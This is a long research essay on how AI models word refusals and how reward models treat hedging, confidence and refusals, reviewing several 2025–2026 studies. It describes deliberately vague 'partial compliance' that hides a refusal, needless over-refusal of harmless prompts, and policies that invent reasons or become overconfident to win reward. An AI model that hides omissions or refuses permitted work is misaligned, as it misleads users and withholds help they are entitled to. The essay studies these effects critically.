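"I can't" ordinarily means either "I'm unable to" or "I'm not allowed to." A customs officer who says "I can't accept gifts" means the second. In the same sense, a model that has the number but isn't allowed to give it can truthfully say "I can't give a maximum dose," but the user may conclude that the model lacks the information. "I won't" avoids this misunderstanding, but it sounds ruder and may invite an argument.

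If the model doesn't have the number, "I won't" is the misleading version, because it implies that the model could answer if it chose to. So whether a rewriter can safely swap the two phrases depends on why the model is declining, and neither sentence contains that information.

If the model knows a drug's maximum dose, "I don't know" is false on any reading. It may also mislead the user about the drug, since someone who believes that a model trained on so much text doesn't know the limit could infer that nobody has established one. "I won't say" leaves the user annoyed but aware that there is something to find out.

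### Which of the five could count as style?

Probably nobody would dispute that what the response provides is content. A notice that something has been left out is harder to classify, because its value depends on whether the user could have spotted the gap without it. Someone who asks for a number and gets none can see that it is missing, though perhaps not that the model left it out on purpose. If someone asks how to secure a home network, a reply that covers passwords and updates but deliberately omits how to detect an intruder will look complete. The notice therefore matters most for open questions, where users are least able to spot a gap themselves.

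A refusal that says "I can't" and one that says "I won't" might deserve a tie if both reasons are true and the user would go to the pharmacist either way. If only one reason is true, the two refusals can't tie, however similar they sound.

An alternative offered in a refusal is usually content as well. A poison helpline's number, for example, may be the most useful part of the response. But "Let me know if there's anything else I can help with" offers nothing the user didn't already have, and adding or removing it probably wouldn't affect the refusal's quality.

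Tone is the part of a refusal that most plausibly counts as style, and adding "Sorry," is very unlikely to change what the refusal does. But some edits that seem to change only the tone also change other things. "I'd rather not give a maximum dose" suggests that the user might get it by asking again, and "I won't help you misuse this drug" contains an accusation. A change of tone counts as style only if the other four things stay the same.

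### What people thought of five ways to respond

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people in the United States to rate responses to sensitive questions. Each participant used four chatbots, which covered dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. With each chatbot, the participant read one question with a benign motive and one with a malicious motive. For example, "What methods are commonly used to prevent network intrusions?" could come from an IT specialist protecting a company or from someone planning to break into one. After each question, the participant read a pre-written response and rated it on seven-point scales. Each participant rated eight responses, for a total of 3,840 evaluations.

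For some participants, the chatbots fully answered the benign questions and refused the malicious ones, and for others they did the reverse. GPT-4o wrote all the responses, following definitions of five strategies. A direct refusal only declines, an explained refusal adds a reason, and a redirection declines but offers related information. Full compliance answers the question. Zheng and colleagues added partial compliance, which gives general information and leaves out the specifics. They define it as "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", and they instructed GPT-4o not to say that it was refusing part of the request.

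The table gives the average ratings that follow from their regression results. Higher numbers are better for helpfulness and transparency and worse for frustration.

| Strategy | What the user gets | Does the user learn of the refusal? | Helpfulness | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | The whole answer | No refusal | 5.38 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | General information | No | 3.96 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
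| Redirection | Related information | Yes | 2.59 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| Explained refusal | A reason | Yes | 2.30 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Direct refusal | Nothing | Yes | 1.70 | 2.72 | 5.15 |

All four kinds of refusal did worse than a full answer, whatever the participant's motive. But the penalty for partial compliance was between 59% and 84% smaller than for a direct refusal across seven measures, including satisfaction, ethical appropriateness and willingness to use the chatbot again.

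Zheng and colleagues also conclude that participants with malicious motives reacted more negatively to refusals. Their regression can't establish this. It has 11 coefficients, but the experiment has only ten combinations of motive and response, so the data don't determine all the coefficients separately. Adding the coefficients together still gives the average for each combination. On average, participants with malicious motives rated partial compliance 0.35 points less helpful than participants with benign motives did, and direct refusals 0.12 points more helpful. Motive made little difference compared with the choice of response strategy.

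### How reward models ranked the same strategies

The team then gave the five kinds of response to five reward models and to GPT-4o, which scored them from −3 to 3. They used 45 of their own harmless-looking questions and 440 harmful-looking ones from another benchmark, CASE-Bench. Because reward models use different scales, the team standardized each model's scores before comparing them.

The reward models often ranked partial compliance lowest of the four refusals, in both sets of questions and whatever the motive. Several models put direct refusal first when the motive was malicious, although people liked it least. On the harmless-looking questions, most models shifted sharply from favouring full and partial compliance to favouring direct and explained refusals when the motive was malicious. They were less consistent on CASE-Bench, where two of the five put full compliance first regardless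 of motive.

Zheng and colleagues say that reward models undervalue partial compliance, and they suggest that this helps explain why the nine language models they tested rarely used it. They are right if a reward model is meant to predict how satisfied users will be, but if it is meant to measure the quality of the response, a low score for hiding a refusal could be deserved.

But the reward models might just favour the usual phrases of a refusal, so the rankings don't show that they were penalizing concealment. GPT-4o's instructions as a judge covered appropriateness, helpfulness and the balance between safety and usefulness, but not honesty. A better test would give each scorer the same partial answer with and without the sentence "I've left out the maximum."

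### Satisfied users who don't know what is missing

The transparency ratings are the most troubling result in the study. Participants rated how transparent the chatbot seemed "in its decision-making about what to disclose". They gave 4.41 to partial compliance, which the researchers had designed to conceal the refusal, and 4.25 to refusals that openly gave a reason. They noticed that a vague response fell short, rating it 1.34 points less compliant than a full answer. But the researchers didn't ask whether participants thought the chatbot had left something out on purpose, and many probably thought the vague response was just a mediocre answer.

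Participants also rated partial compliance as more ethically appropriate than an explained refusal, by 5.34 to 4.51. They were told to consider how well the response balanced being helpful with avoiding harm, so their ratings don't amount to a moral defence of partial compliance. Someone can think a response strikes that balance well and still object if they later learn that it was evasive by design.

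The questions made partial compliance look good. They included "How do vaccines work?" and "What are the benefits of a balanced diet?", which hardly anyone would expect a chatbot to refuse. A general answer to either may be nearly as useful as a detailed one, and a flat refusal would be absurd. Participants were also playing a role and didn't have to act on what they read, whereas someone who needs to know how much of a drug is safe might not notice a missing detail until it had caused harm.

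There are reasonable arguments for giving vague, partly cooperative replies. Zheng and colleagues cite research showing that people use them to be polite when a request strains a relationship. Such replies give an innocent user some help without implying wrongdoing, and they give a malicious user less guidance about where the boundary lies, which may make it harder to probe.

Most of the benefit to the innocent user, however, could come from the general information and not from hiding the refusal. A model can provide that information and also say that it has left something out. Redirection is the closest strategy in the study, and it scored 1.37 points lower than partial compliance on helpfulness. That difference probably overstates the effect of honesty, because redirection offered information on a related topic while partial compliance stayed on the user's topic. The study didn't test a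 response that gives the same general information and admits the omission, so we don't know how much the admission would lower satisfaction.

People who label preference pairs also see two responses, whereas chatbot users usually see only one. A labeller who compares a partial answer with and without the notice learns about the gap from the version with the notice and can then recognize it in the other. Labellers might therefore find the notice redundant because it has already informed them.

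### What developers ask for

Developers' published rules are stricter about hidden refusals than the participants were. In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to say explicitly when they couldn't fulfil an instruction and then try to follow the others. This passage mainly concerns instructions beyond a model's abilities, and it has an exception for confidential information. For harmful requests, the document uses the phrase "refusal or safe completion".

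OpenAI has since revised the Spec, announcing a reorganized version on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new Spec rests on five values. One is honesty and transparency, which according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Giving a vague answer on purpose and letting the user take it for the model's best effort is hard to reconcile with being truthful about what the model does. Another value is to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, but users can't choose to fill a gap in an answer if they don't know it's there.

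Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should be open about declining but doesn't have to give its reasons every time. The constitution treats a watered-down answer that passes for a full one as a form of dishonesty.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, sees OpenAI's document broadly as a set of principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's as emphasizing character and virtue. Despite their different approaches, the two seem to reach much the same position on concealed refusals. Anthropic's permission to withhold reasons and OpenAI's exception for confidential information also support separating the notice of a refusal from the reason for it, since a model can admit that it is declining without explaining why.

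The new Spec also drops most of OpenAI's detailed style guidance. Mowshowitz objects that some of the deleted material, such as an instruction to love humanity, was more than style. Anyone who labels refusals according to the new Spec will have fewer specific rules about wording and will have to rely more on the five values.

### Does a reason help, and does it have to be true?

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested a different kind of refusal, in which the AI says it is unable to answer rather than objecting to the question. They showed 599 people 18 general-knowledge questions each, with pre-written replies from an AI. One group saw nine right and nine wrong answers. In the other groups, refusals replaced two or four answers. In half of these groups, the AI refused with only "I'm unable to answer that question" or a near-identical sentence.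 In the others, it also gave a reason, either that it couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

Giving a reason for a refusal helped when refusals were rare. Among people who saw two refusals, reasons raised average satisfaction with a refusal from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. Among people who saw four, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 could have been due to chance. People who saw four refusals also read each reason twice, while people who saw two read each reason once, so the first group may have tired of the repeated wording rather than the refusals.

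The researchers assigned the reasons, so the reasons didn't describe anything the AI had done, but satisfaction still rose by 0.68 points. A reward model trained on ratings like these would learn to reward a reason whether or not it was true, and a policy could then get that reward by inventing one.

People's ratings did not detectably differ between the two reasons. The two sentences have the same tone and are almost the same length, but swapping them changes what the user learns. A user who learns that sources conflict has reason to distrust the next confident answer, while one who learns that there is little information has reason to keep searching.

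People also preferred wrong answers to refusals. The study's averages imply that wrong answers scored roughly 1.6 points higher for satisfaction than refusals, even though people rated them as less accurate than right answers. Nahar and colleagues warn that training on such preferences could teach a model to guess when it should admit that it doesn't know.

Refusing doesn't appear to earn a model extra trust. Participants rated the remaining answers from a system that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those from one that never did. They disliked individual refusals, but this didn't lower their overall opinion of the system, except among people with a strong need for definite answers, who rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher on a five-point scale. This suggests that ratings of single responses overstate how much an occasional honest refusal harms a developer. However,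 even the higher refusal rate tested was only 22% of replies, and the questions avoided subjects such as politics and religion.

### Stock phrases and sympathy

Many people complain about formulaic refusals, so rewriting them is an obvious use for style-swapped pairs. Wester and colleagues compared ways of denying a request in an earlier study named after the phrase "As an AI language model, I cannot". According to Nahar and colleagues, people found brief denials without a justification more frustrating, less useful and less appropriate than more informative ones. They were objecting to the lack of information as much as to the familiar wording.

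*Let Them Down Easy!* instructed GPT-4o to avoid templates and use new phrasing and structure for every response, but direct refusals still had the worst ratings. The study didn't compare them with stock phrases, so fresh wording may have helped a little, but not enough to make up for the lack of information. A developer who replaces "I can't help with that" with a more original but equally uninformative sentence has probably changed only the style, and is unlikely to make users much happier.

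Sympathy is harder to isolate. Suppose the user asking about sleeping pills hasn't slept properly for a week. One refusal opens with "That sounds exhausting" and then immediately recommends a pharmacist. Another has four sentences about how hard sleeplessness can be before it gives the same advice. Both are kind, but a tired reader may give up on the longer one before reaching the advice.

A program that checks tone might miss the difference between two wordings. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) points out that a measured therapeutic reply and an immediately validating one can both get positive sentiment scores. The replies differ in how soon the validation comes, how strong it is, and how much of the text it takes up before the speaker moves on. The paper proposes a way to audit preference data and doesn't test refusals, but the point applies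 to any rewrite meant to add only warmth.

### Safe completions

Developers have been moving away from a choice between refusing and complying. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to help as much as it could within safety limits. The newer method scores the safety of the response, whereas earlier training focused on whether the request looked harmful. During reinforcement learning, an unsafe response loses reward in proportion to how severe the harm could be, and a response gains reward for helping directly or indirectly.

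Safe completions make the most difference for dual-use requests, which can serve harmless or harmful ends. A mild example is a question about how to prevent network intrusions. If a model can only answer or refuse, misjudging the user's intent means refusing an IT specialist or giving an intruder a full answer. A safe completion can explain how defences work in general and leave out the steps for getting past them. Compared with OpenAI's earlier model o3, GPT-5 was safer on dual-use requests and its remaining failures were less severe. It was also substantially more helpful, because it replaced flat refusals with safe redirections and "non-actionable partial completions".

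The nine models in *Let Them Down Easy!* were older than GPT-5, so newer models may give partial answers more often than they did. Partial answers help users who would otherwise have got nothing, but they also create more occasions for a model to leave something out without mentioning it.

Rewarding safety and helpfulness doesn't settle whether a model should say that it has left something out. The reply "The right dose depends on your age and health" is just as safe if the model adds "I've left out the maximum". If graders consider the addition helpful because it sends the user to a pharmacist, training will favour disclosing the omission. If they grade by how pleased the user would be, the ratings that Zheng and colleagues collected suggest that training could favour not mentioning it.

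SafeSteer adjusts a model's internal activations as it writes, to steer it towards safe content. The stated aim of the later *ALTSTEER* (2026) is to preserve the boundary of the refusal and make the response more explanatory and constructive, instead of replacing the refusal with safe content. The user would then get a reason and an alternative, and still know that the model had declined.

A developer could keep the notice in safe completions too, but only if the reward model scores answers higher for including it. If the developer labels a partial answer with the notice and the same answer without it as a tie in style-swapped pairs, the notice adds no reward, and even a small length penalty could train the policy to omit it.

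## What has correcting reward models for style done to confidence and refusals?

Developers can correct a reward model for style without style-swapped pairs by editing the network's internal activations, subtracting points for long answers, or changing how much each training pair counts. Three experiments from 2026 tried these methods and also measured effects on confidence or refusals. None trained on pairs that differ only in hedging or refusal wording, but their side effects suggest what such training might do.

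### Deleting a direction for hedging

Before a reward model produces a score, it turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers called an activation. The last step usually multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Fein and colleagues looked for the part of the activation that registers a hedge. They gave each reward model hedged and plain versions of the same answers, averaged the activations for each kind, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length 1, is a direction p. They then took out the part of every activation h that lies along it:

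h_new = h − α(p · h)p,

where p · h is how far h extends along p, and α is the strength of the removal.

Suppose a hedge moves the activation 2 units along p, and the last step deducts 1.5 points per unit, so the hedge lowers the score by 3 points. With α = 1 this penalty disappears, with α = 0.5 it is 1.5 points, and with α = 1.5 the hedge raises the score by 1.5 points. The procedure doesn't retrain the network or use labels for which version is better.

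With α = 1, the penalty on hedged right answers almost disappeared. Accuracy had earlier fallen by 9.4 to 30.6 percentage points, but now the change ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6. On RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, accuracy changed by at most 0.6 points for the four newer models and fell by 2.2 points for the old OpenAssistant model.

The reward models still responded to hedging after the removal. On the questions with plausible wrong options, Skywork-Llama-8B originally scored the plain version of a right answer above the hedged one 98.8% of the time when it ranked that answer first, and 87.2% of the time when it ranked a wrong answer higher. After the removal, these figures fell to 74.3% and 23.1%. The model now mostly favoured plain wording for right answers it ranked first and hedged wording for right answers it ranked lower, roughly as a measure of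 whole-response quality should.

In all 20 combinations of reward model and question set, the plain version won more than half the time when the reward model had ranked the right answer first. When the model had not ranked the right answer first, the hedged version won more than half the time in 18 of the 20. A likely explanation is that most of the original penalty on hedges was the same for every question, which masked a smaller reaction that varied with the question.

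These tests used one heavy hedge on short answers, so Fein and colleagues also looked at 257 cases in RewardBench 2 where the removal changed which response won. GPT-5.1 rated the uncertainty expressed in each response from 1 to 10, and the new winners averaged 3.29, compared with 2.40 for the old ones. The correction therefore carries over to ordinary responses, though these ratings don't show whether the more uncertain response deserved to win.

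### The same correction can remove useful information

The results were less consistent for stated confidence, which the team had tested by attaching the labels "low", "medium" and "high" to correct answers. The team found a direction for each label and removed all three at different strengths. The table shows the correlation between the label a reward model prefers and whether the model can answer the question.

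| Reward model | No removal | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Fully removing the directions doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B and cut it by almost two thirds for Skywork-Llama-8B. Fein and colleagues attribute the difference to what the directions contain. If a reward model gives "high" a large bonus on every question, "high" nearly always wins, and the chosen label depends little on the answer. Deleting the bonus makes the label depend on the remaining differences between questions. But if a reward model has little flat bonus, its scores along these directions mostly reflect how well it can answer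 the question, so deleting them removes that information.

The explanation fits the four newer models, since the two with the lowest starting correlations improved with full removal and the two with the highest got worse. But the first two are built on Qwen and the other two on Llama, so a difference between the model families could also explain the results. Under either explanation, it is hard to choose how much to remove. Half removal was the best setting tested for both Llama models and full removal for both Qwen models, but the team could tell only because they had questions with known answers.

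Ranking accuracy can also stay the same when the gaps between scores shrink. In one of the Skywork models, deleting the hedging direction reduced the average gap between better and worse responses in RewardBench 2 from 20.2 points to 5.2. For the theoretically optimal policy, dividing every score by about 4 has the same effect as making the penalty for drifting from the starting model about 4 times as strong. The shrinkage wasn't uniform, so this comparison is only approximate, but a developer who kept the old settings could end up with a policy that learned less about everything, including how to be accurate.

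### A length penalty and an overconfident policy

A policy trained on a corrected score can also change in ways that nobody intended. To test this, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the policy writes several responses to each prompt, here four, and training shifts it towards those that score above the group's average. The reward was

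reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens) / 100.

With λ = 8, a response that is 50 tokens longer loses 4 points. The team tried λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs of 600 steps for each value.

They then asked every trained policy 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, each time requesting one answer and the probability that it was right. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the answers against the key. The policies also took 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after sorting answers into ten groups by confidence. AUROC, here calculated from stated confidence, is again 0.5 at chance.

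| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

AUROC stayed at 0.71 with λ = 4 but fell to 0.65 with λ = 8. Training without the penalty barely changed accuracy or stated confidence, so the penalty caused the damage, not reinforcement learning in general. With λ = 4, most changes were too small to distinguish from noise. With λ = 8, the four runs varied widely, and the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy was 0.29 to 0.52.

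Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They argue that once the policy could no longer gain by writing more, training pushed it towards sounding confident, which reward models also score highly. The results only partly support this explanation, because the policy became more overconfident mainly through getting more answers wrong. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points at λ = 0 and by 43 at λ = 8. Of the 19 extra points, 15 came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence.

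The team didn't test whether the reward for confidence had caused the change, and they didn't count hedges. They argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, which is plausible because at λ = 8 an eight-token hedge lowers the score by 0.64 points, before the reward model's own penalty. But the TriviaQA test measured only stated probabilities, such as 84%, which are different from hedging words like "probably".

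Lamparth and colleagues didn't count refusals either. They think an increase is unlikely, partly because the grader compared answers with a key, but such a grader would mark a refusal wrong too. There is some reason to check, since Miao and colleagues (2025), whom they cite, trained policies with the same kind of length penalty and found over-cautious refusals late in training. That evidence consists of examples, with no comparison to a policy trained without the penalty.

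MMLU would not have shown any of this. Its answers are single letters, and its scores held steady while free-form accuracy fell by more than a quarter.

### Why benchmark scores can't reveal the shift

A reward-model benchmark is a fixed set of responses that the model scores. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no statistic computed from such a set can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the benchmark's designers know the true quality of every response.

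Their proof uses a simplified setting in which a response has only three features, which we can call length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone. The original reward model adds up all three features, and the correction removes length from the sum. The benchmark responses, the original and corrected scores, and the true reward all stay fixed, so every benchmark result does too.

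The only thing that varies is the policy before training. Each feature of its responses follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, but length may be correlated with the other two. If β is the strength of the drift penalty, training on the corrected score instead of the original one changes the averages by

change in confidence = −(correlation of length and confidence) / β,

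change in quality = −(correlation of length and quality) / β.

The table gives the four starting policies from the proof, with β = 1 and a correlation of 0.1. The proof only requires the correlation to be small and positive.

| Length and confidence | Length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Better quality, with a side effect |
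| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Confidence falls in the two middle rows because longer responses there are more confident. If a policy's longer responses contain more hedges, the correlation between length and confidence is negative, and the formula predicts that confidence will rise. If those longer responses are also more accurate, it predicts that quality will fall. These predictions match the direction of the GRPO results, though the experiment doesn't establish that the correlations caused them.

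The proof shows only that benchmarks can fail in this way, not that they usually do. In one study that Lamparth and colleagues discuss, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise. Their benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.61 with how well policies performed after reinforcement learning. The proof also has an exception when the benchmark responses come from the starting policy, because a developer who knows β can then reweight them to estimate what training will do. This estimate becomes unreliable if training favours responses that the starting policy rarely produces.

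The reliable way to check a correction is to train policies with and without it and compare their responses, including features that the correction didn't target. A version that takes less compute has the policy write many responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found none that reported enough to rule out substitution. None had measured confidence in the resulting policy's responses, so the effect of most published corrections on confidence is unknown.

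### A length correction that favoured refusals

Side effects on refusals can show up in the reward model itself if the benchmark separates questions that should be answered from those that shouldn't. RM-Bench does this. It has 1,327 prompts, each with right and wrong responses in three styles, which gives nine pairs per prompt. The right response has the richer style in the Easy split, the styles match in the Normal split, and the wrong response has the richer style in the Hard split.

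The prompts cover chat, code, maths and safety. Of the safety prompts, 284 are harmful, and the right response to them is a refusal. Another 157 only sound harmful, such as "How to kill an enemy in Video Game?", so the right response is an answer and the wrong response is a refusal.

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues used these splits to decide how much each of 74,508 training pairs should count. They first trained a reward model in the ordinary way and sampled many slightly altered copies of it. If the copies that fitted a pair better also did better on the Hard split, giving that pair more weight should improve Hard accuracy. They used these relationships to calculate a weight for every pair, aiming to lower the loss on Hard and raise it on Easy, where style had been helping. They then retrained on the weighted data. About 5.3% of the weights were negative, and they swapped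 the labels on those pairs.

Correcting the reward model raised its accuracy on the Hard pairs from 42.4% to 56.6% and lowered its overall accuracy by only 0.4 points. But on the Easy pairs for harmless questions that sound harmful, such as one about a video game, its accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%, barely better than chance at choosing a full answer over a short refusal.

Any correction for length would cause some of that fall, since a full answer is usually longer than a refusal. On the Hard pairs for the same questions, where the refusal had the richer style, accuracy rose from 74.9% to 89.1%. But it fell from 92.2% to 75.4% on the Normal pairs, where the styles matched. Averaged over the three splits, accuracy dropped from 87.8% to 72.2%, so the correction did more than remove an unfair advantage for long answers.

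Wang and colleagues traced the problem to the training pairs. They searched for stock phrases such as "I cannot help" and found 3,466 pairs in which only the rejected response was a refusal. These pairs had an average weight of 0.51, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. Weights were lowest, averaging 0.27, for the 2,112 of these pairs in which the chosen answer had more than twice as many words as the refusal. Of these, 27%, or nearly 600 pairs, had negative weights, which reversed their labels and trained the new reward model to prefer the needless refusal.

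In one of these pairs, a user writing a story asks how the characters could quietly put out a campfire. The chosen response describes covering the embers with earth and wet leaves, while the rejected one declines to explain how. The pair teaches a reward model not to reward over-refusal, but by word count alone it looks like an example of length bias.

Length accounts for about 60% of the drop in weight from 0.97 to 0.27, since pairs with the same length imbalance but no refusal had an average weight of 0.56. The rest of the drop was specific to refusals.

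To test the diagnosis, the team reset the weights of those 2,112 pairs to 1 and retrained. They also tried a finer target, with separate goals for chat, code, maths, harmful prompts, and harmless prompts that sound harmful. The first three results columns in the table cover the harmless prompts.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Hard, all domains | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
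| Original | 96.3% | 92.2% | 74.9% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| Reweighted | 52.2% | 75.4% | 89.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| Reweighted, with 2,112 pairs restored | 83.0% | 87.7% | 92.8% | 57.0% | 76.0% |
| Reweighted with the finer target | 94.6% | 93.2% | 84.7% | 52.6% | 73.1% |

Restoring fewer than 3% of the pairs undid about two thirds of the damage without lowering the other measures. The finer target undid almost all of it, but the gain on Hard was smaller and RewardBench 2 fell by about 3 more points. It also worked only because RM-Bench already had a category for over-refusal. The target would have included no goal for a side effect without its own category.

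Averages can hide a loss like this. The harmless prompts make up about 9% of RM-Bench's overall score, so a fall of 44 points on their Easy pairs lowers the overall Easy score by only 4. Wang and colleagues compare their results with SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features inside a reward model while it is running. In its best result with the standard set-up, SteerRM gained 10.3 points on Hard and lost 5.5 on Easy. Those averages don't show whether the score on harmless prompts fell a great deal or not at all.

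### What this suggests for hedge-swapped and refusal-swapped pairs

Fein and colleagues wrote hedged and plain answers that are very close to hedge-swapped pairs, but used them only to find the hedging direction. Training on them with tie labels would probably also remove the flat penalty on hedging. But after the hedging direction was removed, Skywork-Llama-8B still favoured plain wording 74% of the time on answers it rated best and 23% of the time on answers it rated poorly, and tie labels would push both figures towards 50%.

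A small number of ties might bring most of the benefit and little of the harm, because every pair pushes against the flat penalty in the same direction, while the pushes on the remaining differences partly cancel. This prediction is based on how training works, and these experiments don't test it. The results for stated confidence suggest that the right number of ties would differ between reward models, and that a developer would need questions with known answers to find it.

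Refusal-swapped pairs carry a different risk, which is that needless refusals could score higher. A reward model may recognize a needless refusal partly by its stock phrasing and shortness, since both are typical of the rejected responses in pairs like the one about the campfire. If a developer labels "I can't help with that" and a warmer, longer refusal as a tie, the model learns to give those cues less weight, even though both responses decline and the pair doesn't show whether the model should have answered.

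Ties could also make the reward model too lenient. Wang and colleagues counted 2,384 pairs in which only the chosen response was a refusal, so the same stock phrases can be a sign of a proper refusal to a harmful request, and ties could weaken that association. Testing harmful and harmless prompts separately would show which effect was larger. The restored pairs also suggest that a developer who adds refusal-swapped ties should keep the ordinary comparisons between answers and refusals at full weight, because the reward model learns from those pairs when to favor a refusal.

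## How can preference pairs vary wording and keep honesty and caution?

The simplest way to avoid these side effects is to swap only formatting, length and similar attributes in style-swapped pairs, leaving hedges, words of certainty and refusals unchanged. The reward model would learn how to score those from ordinary comparisons. This needs no answer key and doesn't directly train the reward model to ignore a warning, but it leaves the existing penalty on hedges in place.

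Rewrites meant to change only length can also add or remove hedges. Bharadwaj and colleagues give an example that expands the sentence "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress." In the longer version, people "may experience" these benefits. If that version is labelled the loser, training on the pair also slightly penalizes "may". Shortening is riskier because a hedge is one of the easiest things to cut, even though the team's shortening prompt includes an instruction to change nothing else.

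A developer who chooses this option therefore needs a filter. A program could list the hedges, strengtheners and refusal phrases in both versions and discard the pair if the lists differ. It would miss unusual phrasings, but it takes little compute and is useful for any swap that isn't meant to change the expressed confidence.

### Swapping words of equal strength

A developer could also swap only expressions that sound equally confident to readers, such as "probably" and "likely", and label those pairs ties. This requires a measure of how confident each expression sounds. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) built one for a system that rewrites a model's answers so that the wording matches how likely the answers are to be right. The system chooses the words from a lexicon of hedges.

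The lexicon runs from "I have no idea" to "without a doubt". For each expression, a language model wrote 20 sentences based on templates such as "It rains tomorrow" and "The restaurant serves delicious food." Nobody can check these claims, so a judgement of confidence must rest on the wording. Three small language models then scored each sentence three times, which gave up to 180 scores per expression. The researchers summarized the scores with a beta distribution, a curve over probabilities from 0 to 1 with parameters α and β. Its mean is α / (α + β), and a larger α + β means the scores agree more closely.

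How much readers agree on an expression's meaning matters as much as its mean score. If two expressions both average 0.7, but α + β is 20 for one and 2 for the other, their standard deviations are 0.10 and 0.26. Most readers would take the first to mean between 60% and 80%, while the second would sound almost certain to some and doubtful to others. Yeh and colleagues compare whole distributions by their Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the scores for one expression would have to move, on average, to match the scores for the other. A developer could allow ties only where this distance is small.

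The scores come from language models, so they need checking against human ratings. On statements that people had rated, the rank correlation between the model and human scores was 0.85. That figure may be too high, because the models' prompt included human ratings of hedges from the same earlier study. Sentences about restaurants also can't show how a patient reads "possible" in a diagnosis. Before using a tie, a developer should ask readers in the intended setting and language to rate both versions.

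Ties between answers that differ only in which hedge they use are fairly safe but don't achieve much. Most models are more consistent about whether to hedge than about which hedge to use, so treating "probably" and "likely" as equal loses little. But the large penalty is for hedging at all, and these ties don't reduce it.

The rewriting prompt is less suitable for reuse than the lexicon. It instructs the model to preserve the meaning of the response because "we are only adjusting the tone". That is reasonable shorthand for leaving the facts alone, but the system is meant to change how likely readers think an answer is to be right, which is more than a change of tone. Using the prompt to produce tie-labelled pairs would train the reward model to ignore the information the system was built to convey.

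The paper's checks on content wouldn't catch the mistake. One uses a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and gives half credit when neither sentence follows from or contradicts the other. The prompts for grading answers and for grouping equivalent ones include an instruction to ignore hedges. These choices suit a system meant to change hedges and keep answers, but a pair could pass all the checks even if "safe" had become "possibly safe".

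### Labelling by correctness

If developers know whether an answer is right, they can label the plain version as preferred when it is right and the hedged version as preferred when it is wrong. The closest tested method is the calibrated reward model of Leng and colleagues, which uses confidence ratings instead of hedges and preference labels instead of correctness.

They train on the same kind of copies that they used to measure the bias, with a random high rating h on one copy of a response and a random low rating l on the other. If y_c is the chosen response, y_r the rejected one, r the score and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), the loss is

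−log σ(r(y_c, h) − r(y_c, l)) − log σ(r(y_r, l) − r(y_r, h)).

The first term falls as the chosen response's reward with the high rating rises relative to its reward with the low rating. The second falls as the rejected response's reward with the low rating rises relative to its reward with the high rating. Neither term compares the chosen response with the rejected one, so the researchers apply this loss to a reward model already trained on ordinary comparisons.

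The pairs came from 12 datasets, with about 2,500 from each. Where responses had quality scores, Leng and colleagues kept only pairs with a large gap between the two scores. In one maths dataset, a small gap often meant that both responses had reached the same answer in different ways, and it would be wrong to reward low confidence on a losing response whose answer was right. Four datasets had no scores, so the team sampled from those at random.

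The table shows how the training changed one reward model's choices on the benchmark RewardBench.

| Comparison | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response: high rating beats low rating | 97% | 64% |
| Rejected response: high rating beats low rating | 94% | 38% |
| Chosen response with a low rating beats rejected response with a high one | 48% | 69% |
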